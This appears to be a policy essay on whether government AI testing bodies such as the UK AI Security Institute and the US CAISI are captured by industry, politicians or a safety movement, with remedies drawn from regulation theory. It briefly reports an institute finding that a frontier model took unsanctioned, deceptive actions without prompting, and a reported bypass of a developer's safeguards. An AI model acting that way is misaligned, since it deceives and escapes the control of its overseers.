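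The legal power to demand access to a model may be of little use against a hazard that the rules don't require providers to address. An EU code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the AI Accountability Lab, industry took part in the drafting, and successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. The lab is a committed critic of the industry, however, and a draft can be weakened for reasons other than industry influence.

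### The changes of name and remit in 2025

AISI began with a broad remit. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle also announced a team for criminal misuse, which would cover fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

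Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Kyle was partly right. AISI's remit already included crime and security, and the new name has not confined it to criminals and hostile states. When AISI reported in 2026 on the unsanctioned actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5, its main concern was the model's own behaviour. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. But bias did disappear as a focus, and Birtwistle could not tell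 whether the government had any other plan for addressing it.

With this episode, researchers can compare the new policy with an earlier one, which they can't do for AISI's first priorities. Carpenter and Moss would still ask why the old remit was better for the public, and what evidence shows that developers wanted the change and helped bring it about. The Independent reports no lobbying by developers, who may not have cared much, since they were already testing for bias themselves.

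The US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the center now says it measures "demonstrable risks". These include hostile actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to tamper with the data used to train American systems.

Requiring that a risk be "demonstrable" protects developers from speculative accusations, which is fair. But tests before release are meant to discover dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. If officials required a demonstration before paying for a test, they would never test for some hazards.

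In May 2026 CAISI, as the US centre was then known, announced that it had renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. It presented the agreements as a matter of national security and said they would also help the government understand the state of international competition in AI.

That same month NIST, the US centre's parent agency, dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the consortium will now focus on innovation and adoption. Its six task groups work on how to measure and evaluate AI, so member companies can formally take part in discussions about metrics. Their involvement is useful if they bring knowledge that NIST lacks,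 but a company that wants its product adopted has a reason to prefer measures that make the product look good.

The Republican Party's public commitments are enough to explain the American changes. Its 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas". Industry may have helped to persuade the party, but an analyst would have to show that, because the party had its own reasons to undo a rival's policy.

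### Testing as an argument against legislation

Yew and Judge argue that developers can gain from government testing regardless of what the tests find. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that companies can use technology to reduce the burden of the law, either by avoiding existing rules or by influencing future ones. They think AI evaluations can help companies influence future rules.

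The argument depends on two claims that developers make about evaluations. They say the tests are rigorous, so a voluntary promise to act on the results should be enough. They also say the science is "nascent", so governments should help develop it before writing detailed laws. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in 2023 in response to a government request for comments. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a Californian bill by citing the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on better tests, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and a law look less urgent.

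Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land under control to deprive a wildfire of fuel. They fear that a government institute could end up persuading the public that the industry's private arrangements are sufficient. The institute's agenda would narrow, because officials would be so busy improving the tests that they would stop asking whether the law should require them.

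This is a good account of how companies argue, but it gives less evidence of how officials respond. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are ineffective, and a test may be good enough to catch some dangerous models but still too unreliable to write into a statute. AISI admits to large gaps in its methods, so developers did not invent the problem. The argument that evaluations are immature would look more like an excuse if a company kept using it for years without saying what would count as mature.

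Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Yew and Judge compare evaluators to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to the banks that paid them, but the comparison fits a private evaluator paid by a developer much better than it fits AISI. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI "monetary support", but they don't say how much, and AISI's budget comes from taxpayers. They quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. The Indian Express reports that the company has since kept Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, so a hazard on the developers' own list has held up at least one release.

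### The charge of capture by a safety movement

Other critics think the people who run evaluations care too much about catastrophe. They usually mean effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The R Street Institute casts safety advocates as the well-meaning Baptists of the parable, but the stronger charge is that these advocates have taken over the testing.

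Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR, the non-profit evaluator, for close ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, then at the US centre, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

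METR is a private organisation, but critics could make the same charge against AISI, which recruits partly from AI safety groups. Marriages and job moves don't prove the charge. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics would need evidence that members of the movement had changed what a body tests for and that the public was worse off as a result.

The hazard lists don't provide that evidence. AISI concentrates on disasters that worry effective altruists, but pathogens and cyberattacks also worry intelligence agencies. It is hard to attribute the criminal misuse team's work on fraud and child abuse to the movement. The White House also removed Collin Burns from the US centre, which Transformer says people attributed partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His removal suggests that the AI safety community has limited power there.

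The two charges of capture also overlap, because developers employ many people who share the movement's fears. Either theory could explain why AISI tests for bioweapons and neglects bias. The theories differ more over thresholds, since a developer usually wants a high threshold for calling its model dangerous and a worried campaigner wants a low one. If AISI raised a threshold without a technical reason whenever a new model came close to it, developers' influence would be the likelier explanation. If it kept lowering thresholds and its warnings kept proving wrong, the safety movement's critics would have a better case.

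### Telling the explanations apart

AISI and the US centre could have arrived at much the same priorities without capture. National security concerns are one plausible reason. Some of AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, and the US centre works with a task force of security experts from across government. These concerns explain especially well the US centre's interest in tampering with training data and in foreign competition, neither of which is prominent in the developers' frameworks.

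Economic policy may also have played a part. According to The Straits Times, when the British government announced more money for AISI in October 2026, it said the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber and biological threats. Testing for those threats makes it easier to promote AI, whereas a report that popular models discriminate might put buyers off. Developers would benefit if ministers thought this way, even if no developer had asked them to.

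A shared research community would produce similar lists without any pressure from ministers or companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry because it has the money, computers and talent, and that researchers generally prefer problems on which they can show progress. They admit that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception. But if they are right, a tester who learned the field from its leading journals and conferences would pick familiar hazards while believing she had chosen freely.

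Finally, testers may simply be right about which dangers are worst. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, and an institute with about 100 technical staff might well put that risk first, especially if other regulators can deal with discrimination. But comparing different kinds of harm requires a value judgment. If the same model unfairly denied 100,000 people a job interview, testing could not determine how many lost interviews are as bad as a death. Experts can estimate the probabilities, but the public has as good a claim as they do to decide how to weigh the harms.

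| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers' framing | AISI changed its tests after developers proposed it, against independent advice |
| National security | Security agencies asked for the tests, including some that developers opposed or ignored |
| Growth policy | Ministers' papers weighed the effect on investment or adoption |
| Shared research community | Testers in other countries chose the same hazards from the same research |
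| Judgement about severity | AISI compared hazards in writing and changed its ranking when the evidence changed |
| Safety movement | Catastrophic hazards kept their priority after good evidence had turned against them |

Several of these could be true together. Government papers about the February 2025 decision would be a good place to start, because they should show who proposed dropping bias and what reasons they gave. A list of the tests that AISI considered and rejected would be even more useful, because its published work shows only the hazards that were selected.

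Researchers could also compare AISI with similar institutes in countries such as Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore. If institutes that depend less on the big American developers chose the same hazards, the developers' direct influence would look less important. The comparison couldn't rule out indirect influence, because the institutes read the same research and may copy one another.

An experiment could measure the effect of developers' framing more directly. AISI could recruit people with relevant knowledge, such as doctors, security officials and consumer advocates, and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups would rank the hazards that a testing body should study, but only one would read the developers' safety frameworks first. A large difference between the rankings would show that the frameworks can influence people's judgement. AISI would then have to ask the group that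 read the frameworks for their reasons, because some might have learned of a real danger they had overlooked.

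## Whether political control of a testing body is capture

Politicians helped choose what AISI and the US centre test for. In 2026 the Trump administration went further and intervened in who ran the US centre and what it could publish. ABC News reports that some critics fear the centre will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. That would be capture if companies had arranged it. But much of what happened in 2026 looks like officials competing for control of AI policy, mixed with hostility towards one developer.

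### What happened to the US centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, started work as head of the centre on Monday 20 April. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report summarized by Slashdot (*White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). Two of the sources said his work for Anthropic had worried officials. One added that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected.

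The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

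Having worked at Anthropic was sensitive because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. But relations had not broken down completely. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the two sides were about to discuss the company's Mythos model.

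In May, White House officials ordered the deletion of the centre's online announcement of its newest testing agreements while they completed an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Hindustan Times carries the Journal's article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified measure of how well advanced models can hack. A week later, the Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

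The halt was partial. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a letter from Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. But he complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the president's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

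On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreigner, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The centre had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, but it took some part in the talks that followed. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Politico report that Fall was behind discussions with Anthropic's executives about restoring access.

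Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), but the administration gave no reason. Khanna's letter mentions reports that the White House had ousted Fall, which the department's statement neither supports nor rules out. The director of NIST has been the centre's acting head since Fall left. Earlier in July, the White House left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

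Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports before August, the date ABC News gives. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. In a letter on 4 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies decide whether to restrict a model and what part the centre plays (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 13 August Khanna asked the department to justify Burns's removal, the deleted announcement and the halt to publication.

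In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. An unnamed White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

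On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks.

Cairncross has since left his post. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill it temporarily. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. If the October plan went ahead, some of the centre's senior staff may now answer partly to an intelligence chief.

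### What would companies have asked politicians for?

Stigler thought that politicians supply regulation. If he was right, a developer that wanted less strict testing would approach the White House and might never need to influence a tester.

The centre's official mission gives this theory some support. When Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it had been meant to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. Developers benefit from a government body that argues against foreign rules on their behalf, whoever came up with the idea.

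The events of 2026 fit the theory less well. Two groups were competing for influence, and the one closer to investors and companies seems to have lost some of it in June. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whichever agency ran it. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to give security more weight, and the Journal described the executive order as a win for them. Analysts told the newspaper that the new process could disrupt companies' plans for releasing models.

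OpenAI also lobbied to preserve the centre's power, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The company publicly called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities. At about the same time, the administration halted the centre's public reports. A captured government would presumably have listened to one of the country's leading developers instead.

OpenAI's request could still have been self-interested. Suppose the centre's tests delay each launch by three days. Suppose that security agencies would usually delay it by one day, but that there was a 10% chance of their holding it up for 60. The expected delay would be

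0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 days

A company would then prefer the centre, even though the security agencies would be quicker nine times out of ten. At the centre, it would also deal with people it knew, who had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI may have chosen the less demanding examiner, as some banks do. Or it may have thought the centre was good at its job, as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters.

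The halt to publication also did not clearly help American developers. The assessments that Budd and NDTV mention are all of Chinese models, and Budd praised the centre for showing publicly how such models compare with American ones. By stopping publication, the White House deprived American companies of some useful publicity, although the centre might later have published something embarrassing about them.

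### The missing evidence of industry action

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for diagnosing capture, one of which is a shift in policy. A shift is easier to show at the US centre than in AISI's first choice of priorities, because the centre had been publishing assessments before the White House told it to stop.

Whether the public is worse off is more debatable. Budd argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and helps businesses avoid unsafe models. A security official could reply that a detailed report on what a model can hack would help attackers. That risk might justify withholding parts of a report, but it is a weak reason to withhold findings about Chinese propaganda.

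The largest gap is in the evidence of industry action.

| Intervention | Official or reported reason | Known industry action |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | A different choice of director; reportedly, his work for Anthropic | None reported |
| Deleted announcement | Reportedly, an unfinished executive order | None reported |
| Halt to published assessments | Reportedly, putting the executive order into effect | OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power |
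| Controls on Mythos and Fable | National security | Amazon reportedly warned the Treasury secretary |
| Closer reporting to the White House | Reportedly, better coordination | None reported |

Most of the reasons come from unnamed officials, some of whom were fighting over who should control testing. Developers may also have made requests that no reporter heard about. But this evidence does not support an allegation of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

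The Pentagon also withdrew test reports in 2026, and AI developers had no obvious part in that. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the department's independent weapons-testing office moved its public annual reports behind an official login. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build profiles of American weaknesses. Critics suspected the department wanted less oversight, especially since the defence secretary had already ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff. Either explanation could apply to the US centre too. The comparison does not rule out industry influence, because arms manufacturers might also prefer to keep their failures private.

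### When a rival may benefit

Stigler wrote about industries that share an interest in regulation, but AI developers also compete with one another. Burns's removal and the export controls were hostile to Anthropic, and its rivals could gain from both. One company might therefore use politicians against another even if the industry as a whole gained nothing.

Amazon's part in the export controls raises the possibility of capture. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that it is "the very definition of capture" when unverified claims by private companies decide what the government does. Rasser writes that Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive told Bessent, and the Commerce Department acted within about a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the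 finding.

Amazon's warning doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because it was a single warning and may have been correct. Amazon's motives are also hard to guess. It develops its own models, but it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and would lose money if Anthropic did badly. If Amazon's researchers had found a dangerous flaw, the public would want the company to report it.

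Rasser has a better case about the procedure. The government had a centre whose staff could check such a claim. If officials don't have to consult their testers, a company is more likely to succeed with a false or exaggerated complaint about a rival. Political control can therefore make capture easier without being capture itself. A developer that wanted to suppress a finding would once have had to persuade a team of testers and their managers, but if one White House official decides what the centre publishes, it only has to persuade that official.

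There is little sign so far that the administration was protecting a favourite. According to the five senators, OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Officials who wanted to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense would probably not have interfered with the GPT-5.6 launch.

In Anthropic's case, the government also wanted something from the company, which reverses the usual direction of capture. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models and punished the company for refusing. An administration that controlled a testing body could apply similar pressure by ordering harsh reports on developers that displeased it and mild ones on those that cooperated. Developers would learn to stay on good terms with the president, and readers could not trust either kind of report. There is no good evidence that the US centre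 has changed a finding for this reason.

Comparing how the government treats different developers for similar flaws would help to distinguish industry capture from political control. If the government were lenient towards all the large developers, including those it disliked, industry influence would be the more likely explanation. Political control would be more likely if its severity depended on how well each company got on with the White House. However, a developer could also produce that pattern by buying favourable treatment, so investigators would need to know what the companies had offered.

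### The case for political direction

President Trump was elected, unlike the centre's testers. No statute protects the centre's independence, although ABC News describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. An elected government can reasonably decide to focus the centre on cyberattacks or to give some of its work to the intelligence agencies. If every such decision counted as capture, the term would cover ordinary politics.

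But members of Congress are elected too, and some wanted something different. Budd, a member of the president's party, asked for more publication. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The argument from elections supports political oversight of the centre, but not sole White House control over what Congress and the public may learn from it.

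The right to direct testers also doesn't include a right to change their results. A president may decide that the centre should test for hacking first, but if a model then breaks into 40% of the test networks, he has no right to report 10%. In August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Ron Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator. He was mainly worried about census and economic data, but the department also oversees NIST, and therefore the centre. The change makes the line between direction and interference less clear, though it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with a test.

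Supporters say closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible. Kratsios, one of the two officials who would reportedly oversee its staff, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Its appropriation has stayed the same for three years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million a year, about five times what the bill provides. But Congress decides on appropriations, so the White House can only request the money.

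Working near the president's advisers could also give the testers some of the influence they lacked when the government blocked Anthropic's models, because they would be more likely to be present for the next such decision. Their presence will be useful only if they can tell the advisers something unwelcome, and the removal of one director after four days may make them hesitate.

### AISI and the ministers above it

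AISI is close to politicians. It is part of a government department, DSIT, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and helps inform regulators. AISI has more influence than the US centre despite having no more legal power, so closeness to government evidently need not weaken a testing body.

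The British security agencies have been AISI's partners, while American security officials took over some of the US centre's work. This difference depends more on politics than on law. AISI, like the US centre, has no statute guaranteeing its independence, so a minister could replace its leaders or restrict what it publishes, as the White House did to the US centre. In 2025 the technology secretary changed AISI's name and dropped bias from its priorities, though he did so publicly.

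AISI's position in DSIT also exposes it to ministers' hopes for investment. Transformer notes a similar tension in the United States, where the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. For that reason, some American lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War. The British government justified AISI's extra funding in October 2026 partly by citing the economic benefits of AI.

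Suppose an American developer is deciding whether to build a £2 billion data centre in Britain or France. AISI has found that the safeguards on the developer's latest model barely work and wants to publish the result next week. The minister might ask AISI to wait a month, even though the developer has said nothing. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be a political decision rather than capture, because the developer did nothing to bring it about. If the developer had hinted that bad publicity might affect its choice, the case would look much more like capture.

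Stigler's theory may therefore describe a danger to AISI better than it describes what happened to the US centre. Most leading developers are American companies that can choose which other countries to invest in, so they can offer a British minister investment. An American president has less reason to fear that they will leave. But British ministers also have an interest in AISI's reputation, because a testing body that hides bad news is of little use for reassuring the public.

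There is no good evidence that a minister has delayed or softened one of AISI's findings to attract investment. AISI published critical reports on Anthropic and OpenAI within two months of each other in 2026, which counts against routine interference. But an outsider would not know if AISI had published a third report late. To check, a researcher could compare each report's completion and publication dates to see whether delays were longer when the developer was negotiating an investment with the government. Messages between ministers and AISI would show who had asked for any delay, and whether the company had asked first.

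## What each theory recommends and where the remedies conflict

Each theory of capture describes a different mechanism, so each leads to a different remedy. For example, a law that stopped ministers from delaying AISI's reports would not help if a tester believed a developer's engineers too readily. Some remedies for one mechanism also make another worse.

### Less power, more checks or different company

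Stigler's followers think industries capture agencies that have something to offer them, so they would give a testing body as little power as possible. Moss and Carpenter recall that, until fairly recently, many people saw deregulation as the only cure for capture. AISI and the US centre already have hardly any power, so on this view governments should avoid giving them more, for example by never requiring a model to pass their tests before a ministry can buy it. A stricter follower might close both bodies, because taxpayers are paying for tests that developers could buy themselves.

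Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from industries that AI threatens, although he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. Lawyers or doctors might ask the regulator to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. AISI couldn't grant such a request, so this is an argument against giving it rule-making powers rather than against its tests.

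Carpenter and Moss would keep a weakly captured body and add checks. The conclusion to their book collects proposals from its contributors and earlier research, and several could work at a testing body.

| Check | How it resists capture | Possible use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice and comment | Weaker groups can see and answer what industry wants | AISI could consult the public on its list of hazards |
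| Press coverage | Politicians find it harder to side with industry | Works mainly for findings that AISI publishes |
| Consumer representatives | The public has someone in the room | A seat on an advisory board |
| Independent experts | Officials rely less on industry's explanations | Academics could recheck a sample of results |
| Review by courts | Judges can overturn badly reasoned decisions | Little, since AISI makes no binding decisions |
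| Review by a general government office | Reviewers have no special tie to the industry | Another department could ask why AISI dropped a test |

The best evidence for press coverage as a remedy comes from cases such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside buried chemical waste. After it reached the national news, Congress passed the Superfund clean-up law in 1980 over the chemical industry's strong objections. On expertise, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies, which had built up their own scientific knowledge, with the federal firearms bureau, which has been much less independent of gun dealers.

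The remedy in the last row of the table may be the most useful for AI. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House office that reviews federal regulations to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their actions. A testing body can help a developer by not running a test, and few of the other checks would catch that.

Moss and Carpenter also discuss dividing oversight among several agencies. If each agency holds only part of the information, a company that wants officials to stay quiet has to win over more of them. But McCarty's work suggests that officials who regulate complex industries often go wrong because they lack expertise. Dividing oversight would then leave each agency with fewer experts and make it more dependent on the industry. The right remedy therefore depends on whether a government's problem is companies winning over officials or officials lacking expertise.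 AISI and the US centre could provide some of the benefit of divided oversight, without splitting either team, by testing the same models and reaching their conclusions separately.

Kwak focuses on whom officials hear from and identify with. He suggests recruiting regulators from a wider range of backgrounds, appointing an official advocate for the public, and inviting competing interest groups to negotiate rules together. He also suggests that prosecuting bankers, where the facts justified it, might have reduced the prestige of finance. Academic advisory boards could expose officials to research that the industry ignores, but Kwak doesn't expect too much from them. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A vice chair of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised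 him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

Academics may be even less independent in AI, because many rely on companies for computing power. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* therefore recommends public investment in computing and separate funding for universities, think tanks and private auditors. It also recommends more technical staff in government, and a voice for civil society before officials draft a law. Wei and colleagues are less hopeful about disclosure rules, which most of their interviewees thought insufficient. Many interviewees also thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture.

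Each of these proposals blocks one route to capture, but none would stop testers from admiring the engineers whose work they judge. Public computing would let academics study AI without a company's help, a legal right to publish would protect testers who fear displeasing a developer or minister, and an oversight board could question which hazards AISI had left out.

### Tripartism, step by step

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite point out that the usual remedies for capture also make it harder for officials and companies to learn to cooperate. They list three: giving officials less discretion, making one agency responsible for several industries, and rotating staff. Cooperation suffers because it grows out of the same repeated dealings that allow corruption.

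A company can follow the spirit of the rules or look for ways round them, and the agency regulating it can be helpful or punitive. When the two deal with each other repeatedly, both gain more over time from cooperating than from fighting. The agency can sustain this cooperation with a strategy called tit for tat, in which it cooperates while the company does, punishes cheating, and forgives the company once the cheating stops. But an agency with enough discretion to forgive can also ignore a violation in return for a favour.

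Tripartism adds a public-interest group, such as a consumer organisation, to this relationship:

1. The group gets the information that the agency has about the company.
2. It can follow the agency's dealings with the company.
3. If the agency ignores a violation, the group can enforce the law itself, for instance by going to court.

When the agency is doing its job, the group can leave it alone, and the company and agency can keep cooperating. But a company that wants to hide something now has to win over the group as well. In the earlier example, silence was worth $50 million to a company, which could buy it from the agency for $40 million. Suppose the group would lose $10 million in donations and reputation by keeping quiet. If half of any covert payment is again wasted, winning it over costs another $20 million. The total is $60 million, so the company gives up.

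The company might still find a group that is easy to win over. In Kwak's summary of the idea, competition between groups should limit this risk, presumably because a rival could expose a group that the company had won over. But the critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. Conversely, a group that depended on donations from worried supporters might treat every minor flaw as a scandal, and developers would then stop talking candidly to the testers.

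Tripartism suits the EU AI Office better than AISI, because the AI Act contains duties that a campaign group could try to enforce. A group watching AISI would have no violation to take to court, but could perhaps publish a withheld finding or take it to a parliamentary committee. Giving the group access to AISI's findings would be a bigger difficulty, because some findings could help attackers, and developers might refuse to give AISI their models if a campaign group could see the results. A more modest version would let a few security-cleared outsiders read AISI's full list of findings. They could say publicly if AISI had withheld a serious finding without good reason, but could not reveal what it was.

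### Cooling-off rules and a small pool of experts

Kwak suggests a longer ban on former regulators lobbying their old agencies, partly because this could weaken their sense of belonging to the industry. Wei and colleagues also favour stricter ethics rules, but warn that governments need people who know the industry. One of their interviewees said that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest in AI less rigorously than those in older fields because they don't understand the jobs involved.

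In the earlier example of an agency that hired from industry, the recruits' typical error of 4 points and bias of 2 gave an expected harm of 4² + 2² = 20. Suppose the agency bans them from working for developers for a year after they leave. The ban removes their bias, but it deters some of the best candidates, and the typical error rises to 5. The expected harm rises to 5² = 25, so the ban makes the agency worse. It would help only if the typical error stayed below about 4.5.

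A ban might also weaken red-teamers' incentive to impress future employers by testing hard. Managers have no such incentive, so it makes more sense to restrict managers than red-teamers.

Paying people during the ban would reduce the loss. If 20 technical staff left AISI each year and received £100,000 each, this would cost £2 million, about 3% of its annual budget. But money wouldn't make up for a year away from frontier models. McCarty recommends developing regulatory careers and training that are more independent of the industry, which would address the shortage itself but take years, and AISI needs its testers now.

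### Compulsory access gives developers more to fight for

If the law required developers to hand over their models, AISI would risk much less by publishing its findings. The risk of exclusion, q, would fall to zero in the earlier calculation, and AISI would publish any finding that benefited the public. Developers could still hand models over late or answer questions badly, so the law would also have to cover timing and depth of access.

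Governments that require companies to take a test usually want to act on the result. Suppose an adverse finding costs a developer $10 million in repairs and embarrassment if the testing body has no powers, but $100 million if the body can delay a launch. In Laffont and Tirole's model, with half of any covert payment wasted, the first body is safe from bribery if it would lose at least $5 million by keeping quiet, while the second would have to lose at least $50 million. A government that gives its testers the power to delay launches therefore has to ensure that they would lose much more by keeping quiet, or supervise them much more closely.

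A partial solution is to compel developers to give testers access but leave decisions about release to someone else. Developers would then have less reason to influence the testers and more reason to lobby whoever decides. That might be an improvement if the testers could publish their results, because a minister who ignored the results would have to explain why.

Compulsion can also damage cooperation. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), also by Ayres and Braithwaite, describes a taxpayer who has misunderstood the rules. If an auditor treats him as a cheat, he resists, but if the auditor assumes an honest mistake, he is more likely to apologise and pay. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that agencies have severe penalties available but rarely mention them. They criticise the American workplace safety agency for imposing frequent small fines that annoyed companies without frightening them.

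Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which conspicuous rewards and punishments made children and college students less inclined to behave well afterwards. They are a weak guide to how a company with a large legal department will behave. But the advice fits AI testing fairly well, because testers need candid explanations as well as the model. A law could give AISI a right of access to use only when a developer refused a reasonable request. Even then, British law might not overcome another White House request like the one reported in September 2026. Parliament could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't easily make an American company defy its own government.

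### Keeping testers at a distance

Kwak accepts that the relationships behind cultural capture also help people share information and cooperate. An agency that banned informal contact with developers would lose some of that information and cooperation.

Rotating testers between developers is a milder measure, but testers then have to learn each new developer's systems. If that takes two months and a tester moves every year, she spends a sixth of her time learning. If she moves every three years, that falls to an eighteenth, but she has much longer to make friends with the developer's staff. AISI could probably manage some rotation, but if the much smaller US centre moved one person, it might lose most of what it knew about a developer.

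A testing body could also separate the people who gather information from those who judge it. One team would talk to the developer and write down its explanations, and another, with no personal contact with the developer, would decide how serious the findings were. The second team could send questions in writing. It would learn less than in conversation, and the company's lawyers might draft the answers, but it would still have the technical facts. This would be hard when a developer has given the testers only ten days.

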